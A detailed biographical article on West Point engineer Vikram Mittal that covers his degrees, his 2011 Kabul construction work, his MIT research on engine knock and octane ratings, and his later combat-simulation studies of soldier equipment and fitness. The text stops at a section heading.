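# Vikram Mittal: Engineer, West Point Professor and Forbes Defense Writer

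## Education, Army service and career

Vikram Mittal is an associate professor of systems engineering at the United States Military Academy at West Point, New York, which trains officers for the US Army. He directs the academy's Systems Engineering Program, is a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve, and has written about aerospace and defense for Forbes since 2020. His faculty page, West Point's *Dr Vik Mittal*, lists his research interests as combat simulation, robotics, engine knock (the noisy and damaging self-ignition of fuel in a spark-ignition engine) and model-based systems engineering, in which engineers work from a shared digital model of a product instead of documents. This unusual mix largely reflects the order of his career. He wrote a doctorate on car engines, designed power supplies for robots, and managed construction in Kabul before joining a department that teaches modeling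 and decision-making.

### Three degrees under several names

Mittal earned a bachelor's degree from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 2003, a master's by research from Oxford in 2005 and a doctorate in mechanical engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2009. These dates appear on the title page of his doctoral thesis on knock and the octane tests, *A Study of the Physics and Chemistry of Knock in Modern SI Engines* (Mittal, 2009; "SI" stands for spark ignition). The abstract page gives the submission date as May 21, 2005, but the year is almost certainly a typo, because the title page is dated June 2009 and the MIT library stamped its copy that same month.

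Sources disagree more about the subjects of Mittal's first two degrees than about the dates. The thesis, the West Point page and three biographical sketches name the subjects. The sketches are a news story by an Army journalist, *Building a strong foundation for the Kabul Base Cluster* (Lally, 2011), and undated contributor biographies from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) and IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.

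| Source | Caltech degree | Oxford degree |
|---|---|---|
| Mittal, thesis title page | Engineering and applied sciences | Engineering sciences |
| Lally | Aeronautics | Aerospace engineering |
| AIChE | Aeronautics | Aerospace |
| IEEE Spectrum | Aeronautics | Aerospace engineering |
| West Point, current page | Aeronautics | Engineering sciences |

All five sources give the same universities and degree levels, and differ only in what they call the degrees. A thesis title page probably carries the official names, because it is formally submitted to the university. The later versions probably name the specialty Mittal followed within a broad engineering degree. That would also explain why the aeronautics label was already in use by 2011, long before he wrote about aircraft for a general audience.

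### A commission and a job at Draper

Mittal trained as an Army officer while working on his doctorate. In his thesis acknowledgments, he thanks several US Army instructors, including two lieutenant colonels, for "molding me into a leader." He received his commission in 2009, the year he finished the doctorate, according to the alumni page of MIT Army ROTC. ROTC, the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, prepares students at civilian universities to become officers.

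Mittal joined the Engineers, the Army branch whose work includes construction, and led a platoon in the 181st Engineer Company of the Massachusetts Army National Guard. This was a "vertical" company, the Army's term for one that puts up buildings rather than roads and airfields. Guard service is normally part-time, and he also had a civilian job.

That job was at the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a non-profit that does much of its engineering work for the US military and the space program. The laboratory began as part of MIT, where its engineers designed the guidance computer for the Apollo Moon landings, and became independent in 1973. It also has ties to Army education. Harvard SEAS's *Alumni Profile* describes Patrick Kuiper, an Army officer who earned a master's in applied mathematics as a Draper fellow and went on to teach cadets.

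Mittal was a senior mechanical engineer in Draper's Vehicles and Robotics Group, where, according to AIChE, he worked on several projects designing power systems for robotic platforms. The biographies don't identify the robots or the customers. MIT Army ROTC gives his title as Senior Member of the Technical Staff, which appears to be Draper's grade for the same job.

### Kabul, 2011

Less than two years after his doctorate, Mittal went to Afghanistan with the headquarters company of the 26th Maneuver Enhancement Brigade, a Massachusetts National Guard unit. On April 21, 2011, the brigade took command of the Kabul Base Cluster, a group of 11 bases in and around the capital. Lally (2011), in *Massachusetts Army National Guardsmen partner with coalition forces in Kabul*, reported that about 9,000 troops and contractors lived and worked on the bases.

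Lally's story from that September gives the best account of Mittal's work there. By then Mittal was a first lieutenant and the design engineer and construction officer in charge of the brigade's General Engineering section. He told Lally that the section was overseeing 531 projects worth $106 million. On the day Lally visited, Mittal was watching a crew pour the foundation for a two-story block of offices and housing for a signal company that had run out of space. The block would be made of prefabricated metal containers joined together on a concrete base. Mittal explained that this saved time because most of the other work could be done elsewhere while the concrete dried.

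At the end of the tour, the *Holiday Edition* (2012) of the brigade's newsletter, Yankee Dispatch, gave larger figures. It credited the General Engineering section with supervising 800 projects totaling $400 million, and with a $22 million plan to double the capacity of Camp Phoenix, the brigade's main base, to 6,000 people. These totals would put the average project at $500,000, up from about $200,000 in Mittal's September figures. A few large late contracts or a different way of counting could explain the increase. The newsletter took its totals from a text the brigade's chief of staff wrote to support an application for a unit commendation, so they may be generous. They also cover the whole section's work during the tour, and nobody has separated out Mittal's share.

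West Point and AIChE both describe Mittal as a combat veteran, without saying where he served or what he did. They presumably mean his deployment to Kabul, the only one that any of the biographies mentions. On September 13 of that year, attackers fired machine guns and rocket-propelled grenades at the US embassy and the headquarters of the NATO-led force there, and on October 29 a suicide bomber struck a bus convoy and killed 17 soldiers and civilians, according to Yankee Dispatch. Mittal's own job, as far as Lally describes it, was construction. Americans often use "combat veteran" for anyone who has served in a war zone, so the phrase doesn't establish that he had experience of infantry fighting, which his later research simulates.

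### The move to West Point

The first members of the replacement brigade reached Kabul on January 1, 2012. Mittal then returned to Draper, according to an MIT Army ROTC entry written after the deployment. Another officer's entry on the same page describes a January 2014 deployment as upcoming, which suggests that Mittal may have been at the laboratory into 2012 or 2013, though the two entries may have been written at different times.

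No biography gives the year he joined the West Point faculty. He was there by 2018, when a research paper listed the academy as his affiliation, but he could have joined up to six years earlier.

His new field, systems engineering, involves designing and evaluating a complex product as a whole, taking into account its users and purpose. The department's recruiting slides, West Point's *Department of Systems Engineering (DSE) Prospective Faculty Brief* (2021), quote a definition from the field's professional council in which the work starts from what the customer needs, brings the other branches of engineering into one team, and follows the product from concept through production to use.

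While an electrical engineer might try to pack more energy into a robot's battery, a systems engineer would first ask how long the robot's missions last and who has to carry the spare, and might conclude that a better battery is the wrong thing to buy. Someone who had spent years on robot power systems would already have met such questions, so the change of field is less abrupt than it looks from the job titles.

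At West Point the subject relies heavily on mathematics and computing. Cadets who major in it learn to simulate systems on a computer, to search for the best solution within fixed limits, and to handle uncertainty and conflicting objectives. They finish with a project for an outside client. In the 2021 academic year the department ran 44 of these projects with 40 partner organizations.

### A civilian professor with a military rank

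The department employs both serving officers and civilians. Most of the officers teach there temporarily. Under the standard route West Point describes, the Army sends a captain or major to graduate school for two years and then to the academy to teach for three, after which the officer normally returns to the wider Army. The civilians, including Mittal, do not rotate this way. The department's organization charts list him as "Dr." among colonels and lieutenant colonels.

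His rank comes from separate, part-time service. Army Reserve officers typically train one weekend a month and about two weeks a year, hold ordinary jobs the rest of the time, and must go on active duty if the government calls them up. Some professors at civilian universities also serve in the Reserve. The MIT Army ROTC page that profiles Mittal also features Michael Yaffe, an MIT biology professor and trauma surgeon who was a colonel in the Army Reserve. Mittal moved to the Reserve, which is purely federal, from the National Guard, whose units answer to their state governors in peacetime. The biographies do not give a date for that move either.

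Mittal was a first lieutenant in Kabul. An older, undated West Point faculty page, *Vikram Mittal*, lists him as a major, and the current page lists him as a lieutenant colonel, two grades below brigadier general. The two pages are otherwise nearly identical, so the difference in rank reflects a promotion.

### From adviser to program director

The earliest dated notice of Mittal holding a post at West Point is West Point AOG's *Dr. Mittal Takes First in Patriotic Virtual 5k* (2020), a July item from the academy's alumni association. It congratulated him on winning the race and identified him as an assistant professor and the adviser to the Systems and Decision Sciences Program. The program, the department's broadest major, combines engineering with management and social science and prepares many of its graduates for business school.

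By September 2021 he was directing it. West Point's chart for that month shows five directors, three for the academic programs and two for the research centers. Mittal is the only one listed without a military rank.

He then moved to the Systems Engineering Program, at first as its second-in-command. The older faculty page lists him as the program's "Civilian Advisor" and already an associate professor. That page probably dates from after September 2021, because the adviser's position was vacant then. In August 2023 he was the program's deputy under Colonel James Enos, according to West Point's *Department of Systems Engineering (DSE) Prospective Faculty Brief* (2023). "Deputy" seems to be a new name for "adviser" rather than a promotion, since Ken McDonald, Mittal's counterpart in the Engineering Management Program, went from adviser to deputy without changing programs.

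Mittal's move from director of one program to deputy of another may reflect a staffing policy rather than a demotion. In the department's 2023 chart, all five program directors were serving officers and all five deputies were civilians, apparently by design. Sometime after August 2023, Mittal became director of the Systems Engineering Program, the post he holds now, so if there was such a policy, either it ended or he became an exception to it.

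## Doctoral research on engine knock at MIT

Mittal did his doctorate at MIT's Sloan Automotive Laboratory under John Heywood. Fuel companies rate a gasoline's resistance to knock with two laboratory tests that date from around 1930. Mittal studied whether the ratings still predict how a fuel performs in a modern engine, and he concluded that they are often misleading. When two fuels score the same on one test, the fuel with the lower score on the other usually resists knock better.

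Others had noticed this before him. The thesis cites work from 2001 by Gautam Kalghatgi of Shell, whom Mittal also thanks among his sponsors. Bradley, Morley and Walmsley had calculated in *Relevance of Research and Motor Octane Numbers* (2004) that a fuel rated at 83.9 could perform like one rated at 100.2 in a lean, high-pressure engine. Mittal's contribution was to measure when the effect occurs and offer a chemical explanation.

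### How knock arises and what it costs

In a spark-ignition engine, the piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air, a spark lights it, and a flame spreads across the cylinder. The burning gas compresses and heats the unburned mixture ahead of the flame, called the end-gas. If the end-gas gets hot enough at a high enough pressure, it ignites on its own. The pressure then rises faster than the gas can expand, creating pressure waves that shake the engine block and make the knocking sound. Heavy knock destroyed the pistons of aircraft engines in the First World War. In modern cars it is mostly a noise problem, because designers and control systems work to avoid it.

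Avoiding knock increases fuel consumption. An engine gets more work out of its fuel at a higher compression ratio, where the piston squeezes the mixture into a smaller fraction of its original volume, but this also heats the end-gas and makes knock more likely. The Ford Model T had a compression ratio of 4.5, while engines in 2008 averaged 9.8. Knock also limits how much extra air a turbocharger can force into a small engine. When a modern car's sensor detects knock, the control system delays the spark. Sluder, Smith and colleagues (2017) explain in *Effects of Octane Number, Sensitivity, Ethanol Content, and Engine Compression Ratio* that this lowers both the peak pressure and the work the engine does. Corrigan and Fontanesi (2021), in *Knock*, still count it among the main obstacles to more efficient gasoline engines.

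Mittal's earliest paper on knock dealt with its sound. In *Phenomena that Determine Knock Onset in Spark-Ignition Engines*, Mittal, Revier and Heywood (2007) advanced the spark in small steps while recording cylinder pressure and sound. They found that end-gas ignites in many engine cycles before knock becomes audible, mainly producing vibrations at 15 to 22 kHz. Audible knock begins when some cycles show pressure swings above about 2 bar (roughly twice atmospheric pressure) near 6 kHz. Mittal shares credit for this work, since Revier (2006) had already described similar experiments in *Phenomena that determine knock onset in spark-ignited engines*, a master's thesis also supervised by Heywood.

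Mittal then found the same signal in the engine used for octane tests. He concluded that this old engine reproduces the physics of audible knock well enough, at least for engines without turbochargers, and that the problem lies in the chemistry. For this comparison he had only a small sample of pressure recordings from the manufacturer, all from one of the two octane tests.

### RON, MON and K

Both octane tests compare a gasoline with a blend of two pure hydrocarbons: iso-octane, which resists self-ignition, and n-heptane, which ignites easily. A technician raises the compression ratio of a standard single-cylinder engine until the gasoline knocks at a set intensity, then finds the blend that knocks equally hard at the same compression ratio. If that blend is 96 percent iso-octane, the gasoline has an octane number of 96.

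The Research Octane Number (RON) and Motor Octane Number (MON) tests differ mainly in temperature and speed. The RON test uses intake air at 52°C and an engine speed of 600 revolutions per minute (rpm), while the MON test uses 149°C and 900 rpm. Modern engines take in air close to the outside temperature, and most cannot run at full load below about 1,200 rpm.

The abstract of Mittal's thesis dates both tests to 1928, but the thesis's historical chapter dates the MON test to 1932. According to that chapter, the industry added the MON test because critics had complained that the RON test was unrealistic. The cylinders of cars then on the road ran almost 100°C hotter than those of the test engine, and the MON test made up the difference by heating the intake air.

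Most gasolines score lower on the MON test. The gap is the fuel's sensitivity, S = RON − MON, and for commercial gasoline it is typically about 8. Blends of iso-octane and n-heptane have a sensitivity of zero by definition. Engineers estimate a fuel's knock resistance under other conditions with the formula

OI = RON − K × S

The octane index (OI) is the percentage of iso-octane in the blend that matches the fuel in a given engine under given conditions. K describes the engine's operating condition and, in this model, does not depend on the fuel. The octane index equals RON when K is 0 and MON when K is 1. American fuel pumps display the average of RON and MON, which is the octane index when K is 0.5.

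Suppose two fuels both have a RON of 96, but one has a sensitivity of 0 and the other a sensitivity of 10. At K = 0.5 their octane indices are 96 and 91, so the first fuel looks better. At K = −0.5 they are 96 and 101, and the ranking reverses. (Engineers extend the scale past 100 by adding a lead compound to pure iso-octane.) The ratings on the pump would be 96 and 91 in both cases.

### The engine experiments

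Mittal measured K in a single-cylinder research engine with a modern Volvo cylinder head and a compression ratio of 9.8. He mainly used seven fuels with a RON of about 96 and sensitivities from 0 to 17. They included a commercial-type test gasoline and blends containing toluene, ethanol or diisobutylene, so their chemistry varied widely. He used five more fuels, with a RON of about 91 and sensitivities up to 11.5, as a check.

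For each fuel, he advanced the spark until the engine knocked, then found the iso-octane blend that began to knock at the same spark timing. This gave the octane index directly. The results for each set fell close to a straight line when plotted against sensitivity, and the slope gave K. At 1,500 rpm, with unheated air at normal pressure, K was about −0.2 for both sets. Mittal and Heywood published this result in *The Relevance of Fuel RON and MON to Knock Onset* (2008), the year before Mittal finished the thesis.

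He then varied one condition at a time, adding some measurements that another researcher, M. D. Gerty, had made earlier on the same engine.

| Condition | Change | K |
|---|---|---|
| Spark plug position | Center to side wall | −0.18 to −0.10 |
| Compression ratio | 9.8 to 13.4 | −0.17 to −0.28 |
| Air-fuel mixture | Balanced to 25% less air | −0.18 to about −0.3 |
| Engine speed | 1,200 to 2,500 rpm | −0.48 to 0.08 |
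| Intake air temperature | 25 to 74°C | −0.18 to 0.18 |
| Intake air pressure | 1.0 to 1.5 bar | About −0.2 to −0.6 |

Intake temperature shows the clearest link to the octane tests. K rose steadily as the intake air got warmer and reached zero at about 50°C, almost exactly the RON test's intake temperature. Above that temperature, sensitive fuels lost their advantage, as expected from the official ratings. Raising the intake pressure, as a turbocharger does, made K strongly negative.

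When boosted to 1.4 bar, the fuels also no longer fell on a straight line, so the formula could not describe them all with a single K. Mittal acknowledged that RON and MON might not be enough to predict knock at such pressures. This mattered because car makers were already moving toward turbocharged engines. Vuilleumier and Sjöberg (2017) later studied the same problem in *Significance of RON, MON, and LTHR for Knock Limits*, using three gasolines with identical RON values but very different compositions.

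One striking comparison in the thesis looks overstated. Mittal reports that the most sensitive RON 91 fuel tolerated the same peak pressure as the RON 96 fuel with no sensitivity, though their pump ratings would be 85 and 96. With his own K of −0.22, the octane index of the RON 91 fuel is about 93, which is well above 85 but still below 96.

### Why cooler engines favor sensitive fuels

Mittal traced most of the variation in K to the temperature of the end-gas. He calculated that, with RON 96 fuel, this temperature peaked at about 950 K in the RON test and 1,030 K in the MON test. In modern engines close to knocking, the peak was roughly 850 to 950 K, and in turbocharged ones it was 820 to 920 K. The end-gas in turbocharged engines is cooler partly because it ignites at a lower temperature when the pressure is higher. These engines also often cool the compressed air before it enters the cylinder.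 In *Impact of Detailed Fuel Chemistry on Knocking Behaviour in Engines*, Cracknell, Prakash and colleagues list this cooling among several features that lower the temperature at a given pressure.

To see why temperature affects fuels differently, he simulated the reactions that lead to self-ignition, using a published chemical model with 2,877 reactions and 807 chemical species. In the important range, 775 to 900 K, heating a fuel with no sensitivity hardly speeds up its ignition, while a sensitive fuel reacts slowly at the cool end and much faster at the hot end. If the two fuels have the same RON, they ignite at the same moment in the RON test. The sensitive fuel ignites later in a cooler engine, which prevents knock, and sooner in the hotter MON test, which gives it a worse score.

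Mittal, Heywood and Green (2010), in *The Underlying Physics and Chemistry behind Fuel Sensitivity*, linked this to aldehydes, compounds that form partway through the process. Sensitive fuels produce more aldehydes, which are fairly stable at low temperatures but react quickly at high ones. The broad idea was older. Leppard (1990), in *The Chemical Origin of Fuel Octane Sensitivity*, had found that paraffins, the family that includes iso-octane and n-heptane, have a temperature range in which heating slows their ignition, while the other hydrocarbons he tested do not.

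The simulations reproduced the main trend in the engine data, but not the octane indices themselves. Mittal also calculated the end-gas temperatures because he could not measure them directly. Zhou's doctoral thesis at the University of Melbourne, *The Significance of Research and Motor Octane Numbers to Anti-Knock Performance* (2020), provided better support. Using a production Ford engine and different simulation software, Zhou also found that K depended mainly on the temperature of the unburned gas just before it ignited.

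### Sixty years of falling K

If K depends on temperature, it should have fallen as engines improved. Mittal tested this with surveys by the Coordinating Research Council, a body funded by the oil and car industries. Its testers accelerated cars at full throttle on both iso-octane blends and fuels resembling commercial gasoline, to find the lowest octane number of each that avoided knock. Mittal compared the two results to calculate K for each car. He analyzed five surveys, one per decade from 1951 to 1991. The 1951 survey covered 450 vehicles.

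A separate paper, *The Shift in Relevance of Fuel RON and MON to Knock Onset* (Mittal and Heywood, 2009), presented the history of K. Average K fell between 1951 and 1961, changed little until 1981, then dropped by about 0.1 over the next ten years. Mittal attributed the long decline to better engine cooling, better airflow and the switch from carburetors, which needed warm intake air, to fuel injectors.

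The average K was still positive in 1991, but a growing share of individual tests gave a K of zero or below. For later engines, Mittal used simulations and a formula he had fitted to his laboratory measurements. These gave an average K of 0.2 for a typical 1951 engine, −0.02 for a 2008 engine without a turbocharger, and −0.3 for a future turbocharged one. The last figure is the least certain, because the simulated engine could knock at up to 3,500 rpm but his measurements stopped at 2,500 rpm.

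An average of −0.02 is practically zero, so for an ordinary new car in 2008, RON alone was a good guide and MON made little difference on average. But a lower MON was an advantage under some operating conditions in those cars, and more broadly in the turbocharged engines that were about to become common.

### Proposals for new tests

Mittal considered replacing iso-octane with toluene in the reference blends but rejected the idea because refiners seeking a higher MON-type score would still have a reason to make fuels that perform worse in modern engines. He preferred to change the test conditions so that the two tests would again bracket the range in which engines knock. His provisional RON test would use air at 30°C and 1.45 bar and run at 1,200 rpm. The new MON test would use air at 60°C and normal pressure and run at 3,000 rpm. He said settling the final values would take a much larger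 survey of engines.

A cheaper option was to keep the tests and change the formula for the octane rating on the pump, to add a fraction of the sensitivity to RON instead of subtracting half of it. The thesis gives that fraction as 0.25, but its equations produce 0.2.

An even cheaper option was to drop the minimum MON for gasoline, which he put at 83 for regular fuel. Refiners could then let MON fall to 79 and avoid adding expensive ingredients. This change alone did not improve the efficiency of his simulated 2008 engine, and it raised the turbocharged engine's peak efficiency by only 0.6 percent. He reported larger gains, about 2 percent for the 2008 engine and 3 percent for the turbocharged one, if refiners also spent some of the savings on raising RON from 91 to 94. Most of the benefit therefore came from the higher RON. He relied on a 1983 oil-industry report for his claim that raising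 RON would cost almost nothing, and his efficiency figures were for 5,000 rpm, which engines seldom reach in ordinary driving.

### How the finding has held up

Later engine studies support the main result, with limits. In *Significance of RON and MON to a modern DISI engine*, Wang, Prakash and colleagues (2017) blended six fuels to vary RON and MON separately, because the two had tended to rise and fall together in much of the earlier research. They ran the fuels in a direct-injection engine at 1,800 rpm. At a RON of 93, cutting MON from 83 to 79 raised average efficiency by 2.3 to 2.8 percent. K was negative under most of the knock-limited conditions they tested.

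At a RON of 98 the advantage nearly disappeared. Cutting MON from 88 to 83 did not raise average efficiency, because those fuels already resisted knock well enough for the compression ratios tested. Prakash, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of Fuel Sensitivity (RON-MON) on Engine Efficiency*, likewise found that sensitivity mattered more in fuels with a lower RON. Wang and colleagues found that neither RON nor MON made much difference when the engine was not close to knocking. With their high-MON fuels, the engine could run at slightly higher loads before knock began, and these fuels fell behind only when the engine was working harder.

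These 2017 papers are not fully independent of the thesis, since Shell employees co-wrote both and a Shell researcher was among Mittal's sponsors. Sluder and colleagues, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Ford, examined the question in terms of fuel economy. They found that raising RON, sensitivity or both could reduce a vehicle's energy use. With suitable fuels, increasing the compression ratio from 10.5 to 11.4 cut energy use by 1 to 2 percent in standard city and highway tests and by up to 6 percent in a more aggressive one. Adding ethanol is an easy way to raise sensitivity, but ethanol holds less energy per gallon, and the blends with 30 percent ethanol gave fewer miles per gallon at the higher compression ratio even though the engine was more efficient.

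Zhou provides the best check on how much this matters on the road. K varied from −1 to 1.1 across the Ford engine's operating range, much more widely than in Mittal's experiments, and simulated cars spent a significant part of their driving time at positive values. But most of the fuel that a conventional car lost to knock was lost when K was near zero or negative. Raising RON clearly improved fuel economy, while raising MON had no effect or made it slightly worse. Hybrids lost fuel to knock at even more negative values of K, so a high MON would be even less useful to them.

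## Teaching and combat simulation at West Point

West Point lists vehicle dynamics and engines among the courses Mittal has taught, both close to his doctoral work. It also lists combat modeling, decision analysis and system design, which belong to the field he later moved into. Combat modeling is the closest to his current research. Cadets in that course study the algorithms inside combat simulations, build virtual prototypes of new equipment and use statistics to judge how well the prototypes perform, according to West Point's *Department of Systems Engineering Course Catalog* (2023).

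He has also written about how to teach systems engineering. In the mid-2010s, the department found that many cadets were unprepared for the capstone, their final client project. *Bridging Systems Engineering Theory and Application in Undergraduate Curricula* (Lesinski, Mittal and MacCalman, 2018) attributes this to earlier courses that taught management processes and mathematical techniques but left out much of what engineers do in industry, such as specifying components and testing whether they work together. Advisers reported that cadets spent the first 30 to 50 percent of the capstone learning the basics.

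The department first added the missing topics to an existing introductory course, which made that course shallower. In September 2015 it started a new course in which cadets take a single design from the customer's need through to testing. One year they designed drones for different branches of the Army, and another year devices to monitor soldiers' health.

The evidence that the new course worked is weak. In 2017, 72 capstone cadets answered a survey, and the 31 who had taken the course were more likely than the others to say they enjoyed their projects, made their own decisions and took responsibility for the outcome. But the cadets were rating themselves, and nothing suggests that the department had picked the 31 at random. Lesinski and colleagues also concluded that the course had increased the cadets' knowledge, but the survey didn't test it. They left evaluating the quality of the cadets'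 designs to future work.

Mittal's latest cadet projects involve unmanned machines. The program for West Point's April 2026 capstone presentations, *General Donald R. Keith Memorial Capstone Conference*, lists him as last author on two of them, normally the faculty adviser's place. Four cadets worked on autonomous bridges and rafts for getting military vehicles across rivers, and five combined drones with ground sensors to deny an area to an enemy. He also chaired the judges for projects on defense modeling and simulation.

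### The soldier as a system

An infantry soldier already carries more than 100 pounds of weapons, armor, ammunition, food, water and electronics. In *Combat Simulation to Support the Conceptual Design of Equipment*, Mittal, Webb and colleagues (2020) argue that the Army therefore can't judge a new piece of equipment in isolation. They analyze what they call the soldier system, meaning a soldier using equipment to complete a mission, and look for effects that appear only when soldier, equipment and mission are combined.

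Mittal and colleagues give the example of a new body armor that protects much better than the old one but weighs slightly more. In a city, the extra weight slows soldiers down, so enemies can aim more accurately and hit the parts of the body that the armor doesn't cover. The better armor could then get more soldiers killed. This is a thought experiment, without numbers, but it shows why trying the armor on for comfort would not be enough, and a commander would not send soldiers into combat in unproven armor to test it.

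The military distinguishes three kinds of simulation. Live simulation puts real soldiers with real equipment on a training site, while virtual simulation has real people operate virtual equipment, as in a video game. In constructive simulation, everything is virtual, including the soldiers. An engineer can change a simulated soldier's speed, reactions or accuracy to test equipment that has not been built.

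The method in the 2020 paper has three steps:

1. Define the problem. The analyst takes typical missions from Army doctrine, simulates them with current equipment and records how the soldiers do.
2. Design a solution. The analyst picks a technology and estimates how it would change the soldier's skills, the weight carried and the demands on attention.
3. Run the operational analysis. The analyst builds those changes into the simulation, estimates how likely the technology is to work, and compares the new results with the old.

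The third step can be awkward because most combat simulations began as training tools and have no setting for novel equipment. A simulated soldier normally detects a target, identifies it as an enemy, turns toward it and fires. The program then calculates where the bullet lands and what damage it does. Mittal and colleagues point out that an automatic threat-recognition system would identify the enemy for the soldier, so the analyst would have to change the sequence itself. They do not model such a system or discuss what would happen when it made mistakes.

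### Four missions in a simulated town

Mittal wrote a case study with coauthors from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point on whether small infantry units would benefit from carrying electronic tools to use against an enemy's communications and power supply. They used the Infantry Warrior Simulation (IWARS), a constructive simulation that models individual soldiers in small units. Many larger simulations treat a whole unit as one object, so they can't show what happens when a single soldier's equipment changes.

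Each mission pitted friendly soldiers against ten enemies in a town. IWARS uses random numbers to decide events such as where a bullet lands, so the team ran each mission 100 times and averaged the results. Survivability is the percentage of friendly soldiers who survive, and lethality is the percentage of enemy soldiers killed.

| Mission | Survivability | Lethality |
|---|---|---|
| Raid | 56.6% | 88.3% |
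| Ambush | 34.4% | 52.2% |
| Combat patrol | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Destroying a bunker | 44.2% | 76.8% |

In the raid, the attackers outnumbered the defenders three to one and killed nearly all of them, but lost over 40 percent of their own force because the defenders fired from fortified positions. The ambush result is harder to interpret because the paper first describes the friendly side lying in wait at a crossroads, but its explanation of the result gives the enemy the advantage of surprise. The low survivability fits the second version better. The paper also describes the patrol inconsistently, as an enemy ambush in one passage and as two forces of equal size on the move in another.

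The team compared these baseline results with reports from small-unit exercises at a similar training site and found that the two "aligned well," though the paper gives no figures for the match.

### Adding the electronic tools

The friendly soldiers then received one of four tools at a time. The tools cut the electricity to a building, located enemy soldiers by their radio signals, jammed enemy radios or listened in on them.

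Each tool added weight, mental work, or both. A jammer may draw 100 watts, which uses up a pound of batteries every hour, while a simple radio runs for about ten hours on the same weight. Listening in takes less power, but someone has to make sense of the messages during a fight. In the simulation, extra weight slowed soldiers, and extra demands on their attention lengthened their reaction times and narrowed their field of view.

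The table shows how many percentage points each tool added to survivability or took away from it.

| Mission | Cutting power | Locating radios | Jamming | Listening in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid | −1.1 | +26.0 | +11.3 | +16.3 |
| Ambush | −3.7 | +21.7 | +4.3 | +14.3 |
| Combat patrol | −3.0 | +28.4 | +22.2 | +26.2 |
| Destroying a bunker | +1.8 | +1.2 | +11.2 | +5.0 |

Locating radios helped most in three of the four missions, and Mittal and colleagues recommended it if the Army could adopt only one of the tools. It barely helped against the bunker, perhaps because soldiers soon learn where a bunker is anyway. In most cases, the friendly soldiers killed about as many enemies as before but killed them sooner, which gave those enemies less time to shoot back.

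Cutting the power disrupted the enemy, but the effort required cancelled out the benefit. The paper describes the overall effect as a statistically insignificant increase in survivability, but its figures show a slight decrease in three of the four missions and an average loss of 1.5 points across all four.

The recommendation depends heavily on how the team modeled the winning tool. In their model, friendly soldiers always knew where the enemy was, which a real device could hardly provide if some enemies stayed off the radio. The method requires an estimate of how likely a technology is to work, but the paper doesn't report one for this tool. The team couldn't compare the results with real use, so they asked infantry and signal officers whether the changes looked plausible. The infantry officers said they would expect something similar.

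The results can also seem more precise than they are. Survivability in the raid with the locating tool was 82.6 percent, plus or minus one point, but that margin covers only random variation across 100 runs. If the tool worked half as well as the team assumed, the true figure could be far outside the margin, and more runs would not correct the error.

A real enemy would also adapt, for example by using its radios less. Mittal and Davidson (2021) addressed this general problem in *Combining Wargaming With Modeling and Simulation to Project Future Military Technology Requirements*. They argued that designers must plan for countermeasures because technology is now so widely available that enemies can develop them quickly.

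In an earlier paper, *Modeling the Effects of a Cyber-Attack on the Tactical Edge*, Mittal, Lesinski and Dabkowski (2018) used IWARS to study attacks on a friendly squad. In the simulation, the squad's average deaths rose from 5.1 to 6.2 when the lead soldier was tired and distracted after an online attack on his private life, and from 3.1 to 5.2 when jamming hid an ambush from the squad's surveillance drone.

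### From a two-mile run to a marching speed

The 2020 study changed what soldiers carried but gave them all the same physical ability, as most combat simulations do. Mittal and Paul Evangelista, an Army colonel and West Point's chief data officer, tried to correct this in *Capturing Soldier Fitness Levels in Combat Simulations* (2024). The paper links fitness to how fast soldiers move and how accurately they shoot.

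Most simulations of individual soldiers calculate movement with an equation that the Army researcher Kent Pandolf and his colleagues published in 1977. It estimates the power M, in watts, that a soldier uses while marching:

M = 1.5W + 2(W + L)(L/W)² + η(W + L)(1.5V² + 0.35VG)

W is the soldier's weight and L is the load, both in kilograms. V is the speed in meters per second, G is the slope in percent, and η describes the ground, from 1 for blacktop to 1.8 for sand dunes. Simulations usually set M at 350 watts, a rate that an average soldier can keep up indefinitely, and solve for the speed, so two simulated soldiers of the same weight with the same load march equally fast, even if one is much fitter.

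Mittal and Evangelista replaced the fixed 350 watts with a figure based on the two-mile run in the Army's fitness test. The run time gives an estimate of VO2max, the most oxygen a person can use per minute during exercise. For men, they used a formula from a 1984 Army study, where t is the run time in minutes (women have a separate formula):

VO2max = (110.9 − 2.79t − 0.25W) × W / 1000

People can work at their VO2max for only about five minutes, at 63 percent of it for an hour, and at 25 percent indefinitely. Multiplying the sustainable rate of oxygen use, in liters per minute, by 308 converts it to watts, and Pandolf's equation then gives the speed.

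Suppose a 70 kg man has to carry 40 kg for an hour along a flat road. If he can run two miles in 13 minutes 15 seconds, his VO2max is 3.96 liters per minute and he can sustain about 770 watts. Standing under the load takes about 177 watts by Pandolf's equation, and the rest moves him at 4.24 mph. A man of the same weight who needs 20 minutes for the same run has a VO2max of 2.63 liters per minute. He can sustain about 510 watts, which gives him a speed of about 3 mph and would leave him roughly a mile behind after an hour.

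These speeds are probably too high. Pandolf's team tested a small, fairly uniform group carrying lighter loads than many soldiers do today, and later researchers found that the equation underestimates the energy needed to carry modern loads. Mittal and Evangelista acknowledge these problems and note that fitness often doesn't set the pace in combat, because soldiers may have to move slowly to stay behind cover or to see where they are going at night.

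### Fitness and aim

Mittal and Evangelista ran their own shooting experiment because earlier studies had mostly counted hits on a target, which was not the measure a simulation needs. Sixty soldiers fired M4 carbines on a simulated range that reproduced the weapon's recoil. Each soldier stood and fired 20 rounds at a target 175 meters away, recorded how widely the shots spread, and did this three times. The soldiers also reported their latest scores for marksmanship, out of 40, and on the six-event Army Combat Fitness Test, out of 600.

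Soldiers with higher scores on either test had steadier aim. The fitted equation is

Spread = 9.48 − 0.076 × marksmanship score − 0.0089 × fitness score

The spread is a standard deviation in milliradians, and one milliradian is 10 cm at 100 meters. For a soldier with an average marksmanship score of 28, raising the fitness score from 420 to 600 cuts the spread from 3.6 to 2.0 milliradians, or from 36 cm to 20 cm at 100 meters.

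Both links were statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Mittal and Evangelista suggest that stronger arms and core muscles hold the rifle steadier. That is plausible, but they compared different people and did not test whether training improved anyone's aim. Soldiers who work hard on their fitness may also practice shooting while standing, a position the marksmanship test doesn't include. The equation applies only to US soldiers firing the M4. It doesn't account for body size or for fatigue, which can spoil a soldier's aim for up to 15 minutes.

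### An assault by fitter soldiers

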